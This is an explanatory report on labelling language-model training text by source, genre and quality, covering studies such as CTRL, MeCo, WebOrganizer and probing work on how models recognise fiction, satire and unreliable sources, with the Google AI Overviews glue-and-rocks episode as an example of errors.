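# Labelling Training Text by Source, Genre and Quality: Does It Help Language Models Tell Fact from Fiction and Hearsay?

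## What are source, genre and quality labels, and what confusion are they meant to reduce?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Source, genre and quality labels are short notes that developers can attach to this training text, recording where a document came from, what kind of writing it is, and how good a person or program judged it to be. Most training text has no such labels. Developers who add them hope the model will be less likely to treat a short story, a forum joke and a journal article as equally reliable accounts of the world.

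Training works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole text *x* of *n* tokens is the product of these steps:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to give a higher probability to the tokens that came next in the text, whether or not the text is true. The model improves by predicting a line from a parody just as it does by predicting a line from an encyclopedia.

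Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, now runs over trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages. Finetuning continues the training on a smaller body of text, such as example conversations that turn the model into an assistant. Older pretraining collections had named parts, such as Wikipedia, Reddit and a set of books. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Organize the Web* that recent collections draw everything from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and come with no summary of their contents.

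### One document, three labels

A chapter of *War and Peace* from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books, might have the provenance label (or source label) "gutenberg.org, Leo Tolstoy, 1869". Its genre label is "fiction", and its quality label is a grade, presumably a high one, since the prose is fluent and coherent. These labels are all correct, but they don't show which sentences are true. Napoleon really fought the Russians at Borodino in 1812, while Pierre Bezukhov, who wanders across the battlefield, is invented. A model that discounted the whole chapter as fiction would discount the facts about the battle too.

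Labels can also make a false claim look reliable. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, and retracted it in 2010. The paper's central suggestion is false, but its labels would all be favourable because the source is a leading medical journal, the genre is academic writing, and the text is orderly. A copy that a crawler saved in 2005 would not include the retraction notice.

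Quality labels are especially easy to misread because "high quality" sounds like "reliable". *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024), an NVIDIA study, defined high-quality text for its human graders as grammatical, well written and coherent, with no missing punctuation and something useful in it. The graders were not asked to check facts. Quality filters also differ in what they select. FineWeb-Edu scores web pages for educational value, while DCLM-fasttext selects pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. Creative writing makes up 1.9% of the web text that Wettig and colleagues studied, compared with 1.3% of the text selected with FineWeb-Edu and 5.4% of the text selected with DCLM-fasttext.

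Ideally, a reader would know source credibility, which is how likely a claim is to be true given who made it and where. Provenance, genre and quality are all evidence of credibility, but none of them is the same as credibility.

### Jokes, registers and weights

A well-known case of jokes passing for fact dates from May 2024, when Google opened AI Overviews, machine-written summaries at the top of its search results, to everyone in the United States. According to the BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks*, the feature told some users they could use "non-toxic glue" to make cheese stick to pizza, and told others that geologists recommend eating one rock per day. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the glue advice to an eleven-year-old Reddit comment. The rock advice appeared to come from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper.

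The incident doesn't show that somebody had trained the model badly. In *AI Overviews*, a post about the episode, Google explained that the feature fetches pages through the ordinary search ranking and summarises them, rather than simply generating answers from training data. The joke was therefore among the pages the system had retrieved, and the system failed in selecting or reading them. A model that had seen genre labels in training might have recognised the sarcasm, but the episode can't settle this because it offers no comparison with such a model.

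Hardly any web page seriously discusses how many rocks to eat, and one of the few to address the question was a satirical piece republished on a geological software company's website. A source label based on the web address would have suggested geological expertise, while a correct genre label would have identified the piece as satire. Google responded with rules about both source and genre, limiting satire and humour in its summaries, as well as user-generated content where it could mislead. These rules apply to the search system and don't change the model's training. They also didn't prevent every error, as the technology site 9to5Google later described AI Overviews again answering a question about how much glue to add to pizza, this time citing news articles about the original mistake. The source was respectable and the genre was news, but the articles were only reporting the advice.

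Inventing claims is a separate fault. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reported an analysis in which one in nine claims in the summaries had no support in the cited sources. The glue advice did have a source, and the problem came from relying on it.

A model can also make the milder mistake of answering in the wrong register, even if its facts are right. It might answer a question about a tenancy dispute with the tone and structure of a forum anecdote, or respond to a request for a bedtime story with an encyclopedia entry. Genre labels are an obvious remedy because they largely describe register.

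Giving all sources equal weight is a harder error to notice, because a model can do it without mistaking one kind of text for another. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) uses the example of a government agency that does not exist. A text in the style of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* puts the agency's budget at $11 billion, and a piece of fan fiction mentions $9.5 billion in passing. A sensible reader would take the encyclopedia's figure. The models tested could correctly say which kinds of source are better, yet they often repeated claims from the worse ones, even though every document came with its supposed web address.

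If a model weighs sources well, its confidence should reflect that. The usual standard for confidence is calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. A model that trusts a rumour as much as an audited account will tend to be too sure of the rumour. But a model can be well calibrated without being able to tell true statements from false ones. For example, if half the statements in a collection are true, a model that gives every statement a 50% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated.

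### Where the labels come from

The easiest label to collect is the web address, because crawlers already record it. It usually identifies the exact site but nothing else about the text. In a sample of 200 billion tokens, Wettig and colleagues counted about 18,500 domain names with more than a thousand documents each, and 14.7 million with fewer. A model would therefore see most addresses too rarely to learn much about what they indicate.

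Labelling a page by kind or quality takes judgement, and at this scale the labelling is nearly always done by a program. WebOrganizer, the labelling system in *Organize the Web*, assigns every page one of 24 topics (Health, Politics, Literature and so on) and one of 24 formats (News Article, Academic Writing, Creative Writing, Comment Section and so on). A language model with 405 billion parameters is given the page and its address and picks a category from a list. The researchers reshuffle the list for every page so that a category's position doesn't affect the choice. Running this model on a whole corpus would take far too much compute, so they trained a classifier with 140 million parameters to imitate it, first on a million labels from a smaller model and then on 80,000 from the large one.

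The format "Knowledge Article" requires a neutral style and publication on a moderated platform or by a reputable source, so what is nominally a genre label also depends on provenance. Satire has no category of its own among the formats or among the eleven "types of speech" that Parmar and colleagues used, so a spoof news story about eating rocks could easily be labelled as news under either scheme.

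*DataMan* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on quality. It rates each document from 1 to 5 on 14 criteria, including coherence, creativity, professionalism and an overall score, and assigns it to one of 15 subject domains. GPT-4 labelled 35,700 documents for $13,858, or about 39 cents each. Labelling a billion web pages at that price would have cost nearly $390 million, so the team used the GPT-4 labels to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do the rest. To check GPT-4's ratings, they compared them with the majority votes of five people and found over 95% agreement, but on only 20 documents, chosen because they were clearly good or clearly bad.

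Later projects use the same method at a larger scale. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter model to label 104.6 million documents, then trained a half-billion-parameter labeller on the results. Others don't use fixed categories. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), a language model writes free-form tags for each chunk of a document and selects which attributes to tag, such as topic, style or place.

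Published accuracy figures for such labels aren't comparable, because they measure agreement with different judges. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) measures agreement with people. Three researchers coded 640 transcript segments by hand and compared the result with GPT-4.1's labels for programme format.

| Work | Label | Agreement | Compared with |
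|---|---|---|---|
| Wettig and colleagues | Topic; format | 93.5%; 91.8% | The larger model's confident labels |
| Peng and colleagues | Overall quality; domain | 81.3%; 86% | GPT-4's labels |
| Parmar and colleagues | Quality; type of speech; domain | 83%; 79.5%; 77.9% | Human annotators |
| *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* | Programme format | 74% | Human coders |

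The highest scores measure how well a small model reproduces a large model's labels, and only on pages where the large model was at least 75% confident. For format labels, this excludes about a fifth of all pages, probably the ambiguous ones where a label would be most useful. Genre labels seem to match human judgement roughly three times in four, but this is only a rough impression because the texts and categories differ.

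Genre labels also lose the most accuracy when the labeller uses very little compute. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) tested a classifier of 73 million parameters that works from a numerical summary of at most the first 512 tokens of a page. Compared with a slower labeller, it lost 2.1% in accuracy on how time-bound a text is and 17.4% on document type. The opening of a page is evidently a poor guide to its document type. The web address helps a little, as WebOrganizer's accuracy on formats falls from 91.8% to 88.9% without it.

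### Control codes, 2019

The idea of training on labelled text is older than today's chatbots. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters at the software company Salesforce and put a "control code" in front of every stretch of text. There were around 50 codes, according to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). Most named a source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum, though some of the names are looser than they sound: "Opinion" and "Thought", as *BOLD* (2021) notes, each stand for a single Reddit forum. The training rule barely changes. The model now predicts each token from the preceding tokens and the code *c*:

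$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, c)$$

Later work calls this metadata conditioning, and the chapter on pretraining covers its effect on learning speed. CTRL showed that labels can steer what a model writes. Given the words "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a weeping spider under the code for horror, and a four-star product review under the code for reviews. For ordinary web pages the code was the page's address, and users could make up new ones. An invented CNN address dated September 2007 and ending in "us-president-meets-british-pm" produced a plausible news report in which George W. Bush meets Tony Blair. The American president was correct, but Blair had left office that June. The label led the model to imitate the style of a reliable source without matching its accuracy. A model that follows labels perfectly may still get facts wrong, or learn no faster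 than it did without them.

Keskar and colleagues also ran the model backwards. By Bayes' rule, a text's probability under each code indicates which source it most resembles, if one starts by treating all sources as equally likely:

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$$

The top three sources for "Global warming is a lie." were Reddit's forums for unpopular opinions, conspiracies and science. When the full stop was deleted, the conspiracy forum dropped out of the top three. The science forum remained, and it was also in the top three for "Global warming is a real phenomenon", with or without the full stop. People on a science forum write both sentences, even if they write one only to dispute it, so the researchers warned that source attribution does not measure veracity.

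## How does a model recognise the kind of text it is reading without a label?

Keskar and colleagues could compute which source a sentence resembled because they had trained their model with a code for every source. Most language models are trained without such codes, but they still have to continue a court judgment differently from a forum thread, and they can tell the two apart only by vocabulary, punctuation, layout and subject.

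### A weighted average over sources

One way to describe this treats the source as a hidden variable that the model has to infer. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate it with a simplified corpus that mixes two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit:

$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{f} p(\text{next token} \mid f, \text{context}) \times p(f \mid \text{context})$$

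Here $f$ is the source, and the context is all the text before the next token. The left side is the probability of the next token given the context. On the right, $p(\text{next token} \mid f, \text{context})$ is the probability that token would have if the text came from source $f$, and $p(f \mid \text{context})$ is the probability, given the context, that the text does come from $f$. The probabilities of the sources add up to 1, so the model's prediction is an average of the predictions for each source, weighted by how likely that source is.

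The weights follow Bayes' rule. Each new sentence multiplies the odds between two sources by how many times more likely that sentence is in the first than in the second.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is". The numbers here are invented. On Wikipedia the next word is "Canberra" 96% of the time. On Reddit it is "Canberra" only 60% of the time, because people there also guess Sydney, make jokes and change the subject. The prompt alone reads like an encyclopedia, so Wikipedia starts with a weight of 0.9, and the probability of "Canberra" is

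$$0.9 \times 0.96 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.924$$

Adding chatty sentences before the prompt, such as "lol my flatmate just lost a bet over this", lowers the odds in favour of Wikipedia. If each sentence is six times as likely on Reddit as on Wikipedia, the odds fall from 9 to 1.5 after one sentence, 0.25 after two and about 0.04 after three.

| Informal sentences before the prompt | Weight on Wikipedia | Weight on Reddit | Probability of "Canberra" |
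|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.924 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.816 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.614 |

The chatty sentences contain no evidence about Australia, and the example holds each source's prediction fixed, so they change only the weights. Castillo and colleagues describe this as the model falling into a "Reddit mode", and point out that whoever writes the context controls the weights. A model that received "Wikipedia" as a label and followed it perfectly would need only the Wikipedia term of the sum, so it would give "Canberra" a probability of 0.96 however chatty the introduction was.

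There is no term for truth anywhere in the formula. "Canberra" does better under Wikipedia only because people write it there more often.

The formula is also just a rule of probability, so it doesn't show how a neural network arrives at its predictions. A network could produce the right averages without containing anything that corresponds to the formula's weights.

### Do networks keep track of the weights?

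A model can be designed to weight the possible sources of a text explicitly. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained models on eight sources and gave each source its own block of parameters, an "expert", in every layer. When the source of a new text was unknown, they used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of each source and weighted the experts accordingly. After about 100,000 tokens of Reddit comments, the weights were around 80% Reddit, 11% general web text and 8% news. For research papers on COVID-19, a source not included in the training data, the weights were split between medical papers and two kinds of news.

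On eight unfamiliar sources, the largest model had an average perplexity of 17.1 when its experts were mixed using continually updated weights, compared with 21.1 for the best single expert. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) But an ordinary model that took the same compute to run also scored 17.1. It had no experts or labels and was trained on equal amounts of each source in the training data. At that size, the ordinary model seems to have lost little by having to infer the source from the text.

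Very small models allow a more direct check, because researchers can generate the training data and know the correct probabilities exactly. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained a transformer, the standard design for language models, to predict sequences from a process with three hidden states. A linear projection of the model's internal activity recovered the correct probability of each hidden state.

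In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained models of only 4,051 parameters on data consisting of a cause and two effects in shuffled order. If an effect matches its cause 80% of the time, seeing one effect gives odds of 4 to 1 about the cause, two that agree give 16 to 1, and two that disagree cancel out. For some symbols, the researchers never trained the models to infer the cause from both effects together. The models' errors on these withheld cases were about ten times their overall average, but still far below those of a random baseline. Altering the models' internal "belief" about the cause also changed their predictions as Bayes' rule requires, which is better evidence than a correlation.

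Tests on full-size models have to be less direct, because nobody can write down the correct weights for the whole web. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 answers in the voice of, for example, a psychopath or a moral nihilist, then asked whether it would say various things. The probability of answering in character rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off, much as the Reddit weight does in the table. A Bayesian formula fitted to part of the data predicted the rest with a correlation of 0.98, averaged over five personas. The formula fitted only if each further example counted for less than the one before, so the model wasn't treating the examples as independent evidence. The result makes it plausible that large models accumulate evidence about who is speaking,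 but the experiment tested personas rather than sources, and a formula that fits behaviour this well could still be wrong about the mechanism.

### Genre and style inside the model

Researchers can also look directly for information about genre in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a text's genre from these activations. If the probe can do this for text it was not trained on, the activations contain information about genre.

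Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, did this with Mistral-7B. They used 3,914 machine-written passages in five categories (instructions, explanation, speech, narrative and code) and real web pages in eight registers, including news reports, opinion, personal blogs and persuasion. They scored the probes by macro F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, counts every category equally and has a maximum of 1. The best probes scored 0.98 on the machine-written passages and 0.71 on the web pages. They also beat probes on a copy of the model with random parameters, so their scores depended partly on what the model had learned in training.

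The 0.71 is the more useful figure. Code and narrative are easy to tell apart even without a language model, but opinion, persuasion and personal blogs overlap on the real web. The eight registers did not include fiction.

Style can identify a source much more narrowly than genre does. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, probed models of 1.5 billion parameters with 2,157 *Guardian* articles by 13 authors. Because all the articles come from the same newspaper, their web domain would not help distinguish one author from another. Probes on the later layers identified the author correctly every time from no more than the first 100 tokens of each article. Some of this accuracy may come from subject matter, since journalists tend to return to the same topics.

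The same researchers compared models trained with and without labels. Probes for authorship, topic and quality scored lowest on the model trained without labels. Labels seem to have made these properties easier to read from the activations. However, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found the opposite for short, unlabelled prompts in artificial grammars.

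### Truth depends on the surrounding text

If a model's reading of a claim depends on its guess about the source, the surrounding text should affect how the model represents that claim's truth. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured this effect in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They had each model argue for and against a statement. The difference between its activations in the true case and the false case gave them a "truth vector", a direction that separates true from false. They then added a passage of context and measured how far the vector turned. The statements came from four datasets, including fact-checks, film synopses and questions about lobbying law.

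The vectors with and without context were nearly at right angles in the early layers and most alike in the middle ones. After that they either stayed close or moved apart again, depending on the dataset. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradicting passages turned it 18 degrees more than random Wikipedia paragraphs of the same length, and agreeing passages turned it 7 degrees less. These turns didn't consistently match changes in the model's answers. The passages varied in content rather than in genre.

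Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) address genre more directly in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers in Google's Gemma 3 27B, then replayed ready-made conversations to the model. In one, the assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Afterwards, the probe scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, and the model's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to 0%. Its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the representation flipped back and forth as the speaker changed.

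Stories changed the model's representation of the relevant facts much less than the conversations did. The representation hardly changed after the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. It changed somewhat more after a story in which a language model with the same name as the model becomes conscious.

The model may have recognised the stories as fiction and set them aside, but there were only two stories, and they differed from the conversations in more than genre. The assistant was playing a part in the conversations, whereas in the stories it was an author fulfilling a request. The researchers favour an explanation based on role-play. They also measured the representations after an answer was in place, so they couldn't show that these representations cause the answers.

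### Bikini Bottom and Norminsk

A fictional statement differs slightly from a false one. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is correct in the world of a well-known cartoon, and it probably appears many times in a model's training text. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared such statements with true ones, with false ones about real things, and with "synthetic" ones about things that appear nowhere, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. The study tested 21 models on statements about cities, medical treatments and the meanings of words.

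The first comparison ranked the kinds of statement by the probability the models assigned to the final word or phrase. True statements came first on average, followed by false ones, fiction and synthetic statements. False claims about real cities were therefore more predictable, on average, than correct claims about invented ones. Probability seems to track familiarity at least as much as truth, so a model that relied on it to detect falsehood would reject a correct statement about Bikini Bottom before one that put Palembang in the wrong country.

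The researchers then put 100 fictional or synthetic statements in front of a true one and asked models whether the true statement was true, false or neither. They counted how often models called it true without the extra text but not with it.

| Statements placed in front | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, imitating the spelling of real-world statements | 51% | 49% |
| Synthetic, imitating the spelling of fictional statements | 53% | 67% |
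| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and correct within the fiction | 17% | 29% |

*Median share of true statements that models stopped calling true, from Dies and colleagues.*

One explanation, based on the mixture account, is that a hundred sentences about places that don't exist are good evidence that the next sentence belongs to the same sort of document. The model's training data includes cartoons and novels alongside ordinary geography, but no source that mentions Norminsk. Unfamiliar words might also just make answers erratic, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

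Dies and colleagues also tried a version with probes. They retrained the probe with fictional or synthetic statements relabelled as true, and fewer than 8% of true statements changed classification in any of the three subjects. This was a much milder test, because the models read no extra text and the true statements kept their own label.

### Recognition that goes unused

When researchers probe a model's activations for genre or fiction, their classifier does the recognising, and the model itself may not use the same information. Even a model that can name the genre when asked may ignore it when answering a different question. In the SMeL Test, for example, some models ranked sources correctly and then repeated claims from the unreliable ones.

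Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B-it 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real things. From the fifth layer onwards, a probe separated the invented from the real without error, yet the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. The researchers then strengthened the signal that the probe had found. One version of the signal reduced fabrication to about 40%, while another, computed from the model's own activations, increased it.

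The probe probably detected familiarity rather than existence, because it could also separate obscure real entities from famous ones almost perfectly. Familiarity would be a poor guide to fiction, since the fictional Bikini Bottom is better known than many real towns.

In a small example from *Contrastive Projection* (2026), Microsoft's language model Phi-2 correctly gave the height of Mount Cook in New Zealand as 3,724 metres and put the invented Mount Silverhorn at about 2,800 metres. It was almost equally confident in both answers, so someone who saw only the answers and their probabilities would have had little reason to trust one over the other. Inside the model, however, words connected with mountains and climbing surfaced for Mount Cook, while only plausible numbers surfaced for Silverhorn.

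A model that recognises what kind of text it is reading does not necessarily use that recognition when it learns from the text. Identifying a chapter as fiction helps the model predict the next word, but the training step then adjusts parameters shared by every source. The model could store Pierre Bezukhov's walk across Borodino as an event in a novel or as an event in the real battle, and predict the chapter equally well. Finetuning experiments, covered in a later chapter, show that models can absorb claims from documents that they recognise as false.

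### What a label could add

The most obvious benefit of a correct label is that it identifies the source before the text begins. Without a label, the model has no style to go on at the first token and can only weight each source by how common it was in training.

How much this is worth depends on what the text has already revealed. Castillo and colleagues express it as a conditional mutual information:

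$$I(Y; F \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F)$$

$C$ is the context, $Y$ is the text that follows, $F$ is the label, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The formula gives how much a label reduces uncertainty about the following text once the context is known. In the Canberra example, if "Canberra or not" is the only question, learning the source after one informal sentence removes about 0.15 bits of uncertainty. After three informal sentences, it removes only 0.02 bits, because the style already nearly identifies the source.

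Larger models may need source labels less. Gururangan and colleagues also trained ordinary models with a source label before each text and compared them with unlabelled models trained on the same balanced data. The label lowered perplexity from 19.9 to 19.2 in the smallest model. In the three larger sizes it changed perplexity by 0.2 or less, and in one of them the labelled model was very slightly worse.

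A label can also carry information that isn't in the text. If a hoax site's writers copy the style of a genuine news site exactly, every sentence is equally likely on either site, so each one multiplies the odds by 1. Weights that start at 90% genuine and 10% hoax stay there, however long the article is. A label naming the site would settle whether it is genuine or a hoax, provided the model had learned what that name implies. A genre label wouldn't help, because both sites publish news. Even a label naming the source can't identify a false report from one that is usually right, such as the vaccine paper in *The Lancet*.

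The pretraining benefits measured so far don't seem to depend on outside information of this kind. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), a language model read each document and wrote a topic of two or three words, such as "gaming forum". Training with these topics worked about as well as training with web addresses, even though the topics came only from the documents themselves. This method would give the hoax and the genuine report the same label.

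## What changes when labels are added during pretraining?

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, the study that compared topics with web addresses, Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested whether labels help an ordinary language model learn faster. They wanted a model that benefits from labels during training and then works without them, unlike Keskar and colleagues' model, which was built to be used with control codes. They call the method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown".

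### How MeCo works

MeCo divides pretraining into two stages. During the first 90%, every document starts with the domain name of its website. For a Wikipedia article, the input is the line "URL: en.wikipedia.org", then a blank line, then the article. The label omits the rest of the address, so all pages on a site share it.

The model reads the label but doesn't practise predicting it. Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the tokens that actually come next. For a label *c* and a document *x* of *n* tokens, the loss is

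$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The sum covers only the document's tokens. In preliminary trials, including the label's tokens slightly lowered the model's later test scores.

In the last 10% of pretraining, called the cooldown, the model trains on unlabelled documents it hasn't seen before. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, continues its gradual decrease from the first stage. Without a cooldown, the model does badly on unlabelled questions, as the next chapter discusses.

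### One point on ten tests

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues used MeCo to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. They then tested it without labels on ten sets of questions, with five worked examples before each question. It averaged 56.7%, compared with 55.7% for a standard model trained on the same amount of text. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo needed a third less data. It also used about a third less computing time, since the web addresses were already in the corpus.

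Labels didn't make the model better at predicting text. On held-out text, the labelled model's perplexity was 13.3, against 13.2 for the standard model and 12.9 for the one trained on 240 billion tokens. The evidence that labels speed up learning therefore comes only from the test questions.

Because pretraining is expensive, the researchers ran each setting only once. To estimate how much results vary by chance, they took a standard model that was 90% trained and finished its training three times on different data. The three averages were 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6%, so a gain of a full point looks large. However, the three models shared the first 90% of their training, so this check doesn't measure any variation that arises there.

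The gain is also uneven across tests. OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, rose by 5.2 points and accounts for about half of the improvement in the average. Three of the ten scores fell. The standard model's own OpenBookQA score was 50.2% after 48 billion tokens, 44.2% after 128 billion and 46.0% at the end of training, so part of the 5.2 points may be random variation.

Average scores were also higher with MeCo for other model sizes and other collections of web text, so the whole effect is unlikely to be chance. Results on TruthfulQA are less consistent. Of the ten tests, it comes closest to measuring whether a model has learned true claims rather than false ones, because it asks questions that many people answer with a popular misconception.

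| Model and training text | Ten-test average: standard | Ten-test average: MeCo | TruthfulQA: standard | TruthfulQA: MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, DCLM | 51.5 | 51.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 55.7 | 56.7 | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 59.2 | 59.8 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion, DCLM (half the tokens) | 57.8 | 58.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 32.0 | 39.5 |
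| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 53.2 | 54.0 | 36.7 | 38.9 |

*Scores in per cent, from Gao and colleagues. C4 and RefinedWeb are other collections of web pages.*

MeCo improved the TruthfulQA scores of 1.6-billion-parameter models on all three collections, but it lowered scores at the other three model sizes, though only slightly for the largest. TruthfulQA is also an odd measure of progress, because the standard 1.6-billion-parameter model's score fell from 39.1% to 35.2% between 16 and 160 billion tokens, while its average across ten tests rose from 48.7% to 55.7%. These figures support a modest claim about learning speed, but they don't establish that labelled training makes a model more truthful.

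### Meaningless labels work just as well

MeCo worked equally well when Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The model averaged 56.7% with either kind of label. All the pages from one site still shared a string, but the string gave no hint of what sort of site it was. MeCo's benefit therefore may not come from the model learning to take Wikipedia more seriously than a gossip site.

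The benefit therefore doesn't depend on recognising site names. The researchers concluded that labels help mainly by grouping related documents, and the results from their other variants fit this explanation. The model trained with full web addresses scored 56.8%, and the one trained with machine-written topics scored 56.6%. Even the model whose labels kept only the ending of the domain name, such as "org", scored 56.2%, half a point above the standard model. With one run per variant, these differences are too small to rank the labels.

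A model could in principle learn which groups are reliable even when their labels are random strings such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", much as a newspaper reader can come to trust an anonymous columnist after enough accurate columns. Gao and colleagues propose two explanations for the gain, either of which would raise the average score. The model may learn to prioritise documents from useful groups, or the labels may simply help it organise the training text, without it learning which groups are better.

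MeCo's gain is evidence that labels speed up learning, but it doesn't show whether the model learned which sources to rely on. To test that, an experiment would have to include labelled sources that disagree about a fact and check which source's version the model gives. MeCo's tests contain no such disagreement.

Even the largest sites make up a small part of the training text. Wikipedia, the most common domain in DCLM, supplies 0.256% of the documents, *The Guardian* 0.207%, and FanFiction.net, an archive of stories by amateur writers, 0.148%. When the researchers named only the sites with roughly a thousand documents or more and marked the rest "unknown", the average was 56.4%, which is 0.3 points lower than with every site named. Rare sites may therefore contribute to the gain, but 0.3 points is a small difference for single runs.

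### Which labels speed up learning?

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared several kinds of label by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Like Gao and colleagues, the team labelled 90% of the text, but they spread the unlabelled 10% throughout training instead of saving it for the end. One model was trained with full web addresses, another with grades for educational quality, and a third with WebOrganizer's topic and format categories.

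The address was the only label that helped. With five worked examples before each question, it raised the average score on nine tests from 46.7% to 47.8%, and the model matched the fully trained standard model after 60 billion tokens. Without examples, the address-trained model scored 46.9% and the standard model 46.7%. The longer prompt may help by giving the model more evidence about the kind of text it is reading, so that it can use the groupings it learned from labels.

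In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the other labels. They kept the same model and data but made the labels more detailed. They also tried putting each label after the text, where the model had to predict it.

| Label | Placed before the text | Placed after the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, three grades | 46.6 | 47.1 |
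| Quality, two-digit score | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free-form phrases | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five blank tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 | not tested |

*Average score on nine tests, in per cent, from *Beyond URLs*. The standard model scored 46.7.*

The two studies disagree about quality labels mainly because they used different versions of the same score. FineWeb-Edu contains only pages that its classifier rated 3 or higher out of 5, so the rounded label can only be 3, 4 or 5, and it separates documents that are already fairly similar. The detailed version multiplies the unrounded score by ten, giving whole numbers from 25 to 50. The detailed topic and format labels replaced fixed categories with short phrases that a language model wrote for each document, much like the topic labels that had worked for Gao and colleagues.

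The researchers concluded that a label's usefulness depends on its detail. If detail means the number of different labels, that can't be the whole explanation, because the quality scores have 26 possible values and helped, while the fixed topics and formats have 576 combinations and didn't. The blank tokens carry no information about the document and, unlike the random strings, don't group documents, yet the model trained with them scored 0.4 points above the standard one.

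The model may have learned to use the blank tokens to sort texts by quality without being given quality labels. It relied less on one of the five tokens when processing high-quality documents than when processing poorer ones. This pattern fits that explanation but doesn't show that the sorting caused the higher score.

These small differences are somewhat uncertain. The researchers repeated a setting three times only if it had beaten the standard model, and the standard model's score apparently comes from a single run. If that run scored low by chance, every label would look more helpful than it is.

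When a label comes after the text, the model has to predict it from what it has just read. This helped less than the best labels placed in front, and more detailed labels weren't always better. The model trained to predict two-digit quality scores did so very accurately but gained almost nothing on the nine tests. The researchers suspect that too much of its learning went into predicting the scores. Probes of its activations gave some support to this, revealing more about a document's quality but less about its topic than probes of the model that predicted the three grades.

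### Parts of an address, and several labels at once

The domain in a web address indicates the publisher, and the path after it often indicates the subject, as in "wiki/Metadata". In *Beyond URLs*, labels with only the domain gave an average of 47.2%, only the path 46.9%, and only the opening "https://" 46.6%. Neither the domain nor the path alone matched the full address, so both seem to contribute.

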